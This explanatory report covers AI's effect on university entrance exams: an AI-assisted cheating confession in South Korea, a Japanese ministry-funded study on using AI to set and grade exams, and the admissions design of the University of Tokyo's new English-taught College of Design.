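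Han's marks had made people suspicious for months before he confessed. A candidate who used AI for just enough answers to pass would attract much less attention, so exam organisers can't rely on strange scores to reveal cheating. One confession also doesn't show how common such cheating is.

South Korea held its annual college entrance exam four days after the confession. The prime minister had acknowledged public concern about AI earlier that week, and her office promised to oversee the exam closely until it ended.

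The risk of cheating with AI is still easier to manage in an exam hall than in an application written at home. Organisers can search candidates, ban phones and watch the room, and a cheat has to get past those measures during the exam. An applicant writing a statement at home has weeks to use AI and doesn't have to hide it from anyone.

### Could AI set and grade the exams?

Japan's education ministry is paying for research on this question, but it commissioned the work before LifePrompt's April result. The project was new in fiscal 2025, which began in April 2025, and the ministry planned to run it through fiscal 2026. Saga University leads it with Tohoku and Kansai universities, on a budget of 10 million yen a year (Saga University, 2025).

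According to the ministry's outline of the project, setting and grading exams takes up a great deal of staff time, especially writing the questions, and mistakes still occur. Staff who write questions also have less time for research. The ministry's reasons for the project are unrelated to AI beating applicants.

The universities plan to survey and interview admissions staff across the country, then simulate particular uses of AI to find out what it can and can't do. They will use the results to write guidelines on dividing work between people and AI, protecting confidential information, and handling legal and ethical risks. The planned advisers include Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, the testing company Prometric and Saga Prefecture's board of education.

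LifePrompt's results suggest that AI would be more useful for checking and grading exams in some subjects than in others. A model that can solve every problem on a Tokyo mathematics paper could check a draft paper for errors and find solutions the examiner hadn't considered. A model whose own essays connect facts badly would be much riskier to use as the only grader of history essays, although judging an argument is a different task from writing one. Confidentiality also matters more than in most office work, since a leaked draft could force a university to replace a whole paper.

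### Why does Tokyo's new faculty skip the second-stage exam?

The University of Tokyo plans to open UTokyo College of Design, its first new faculty since 1958, in September 2027. It will teach entirely in English, and its applicants won't sit the university's usual second-stage exam.

The University of Tokyo's *UTokyo College of Designの開設* (2025) announced the faculty on April 4, 2025, two days before Nikkei reported that o1 had passed the entrance exam, so the faculty was not a response to that result either. Todai Shimbun's *Prospective Dean Miles Pennington sets out vision in interview* (2025) reports that the idea was already part of the university's unsuccessful 2023 bid for a government research excellence programme.

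The University of Tokyo's *Overview of the UTokyo College of Design* (2025), dated July 11, describes two admission routes with 50 places each. Applicants take the Common Test for one route and submit results from a test such as the SAT or the International Baccalaureate for the other. Both groups submit school records, evaluation letters and essays, and have an interview. Issei Nishioka, an education writer, reported in September 2026 that applicants must also complete a video task in English and show what they have done outside class.

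The university says it aims to train people who can combine several fields to work on problems such as climate change and an ageing population. In *｢全部英語｣｢学部決めずに入学｣* (2026), Nishioka also cites worldwide competition for students and the loss of talented Japanese to other countries as background. An English-language faculty with an autumn start is a sensible response to both, and an exam that requires long answers in Japanese would exclude many of the foreign students the university wants.

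Every applicant to the faculty still needs a standardised test result, so it is also a poor example of a university giving up on exams because of AI. For half the places, that test is the Common Test, on which ChatGPT's score was nearly perfect. Applicants can use AI more easily on the essays than on the exam papers they replace, though the interview lets the university check whether applicants understand what they submitted.

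The change affects few students. Okada (2026) reports in *東大、「価値創造学部」新設へ* that the new faculty will have 100 of the university's 3,061 undergraduate places, about 3%. The university is cutting places elsewhere, including 53 in letters and 40 in agriculture, so its total intake will fall by two. Applications for the first class opened in autumn 2026. The university plans to announce decisions in February or March 2027, around the time most other applicants sit the second-stage exam or wait for their results.
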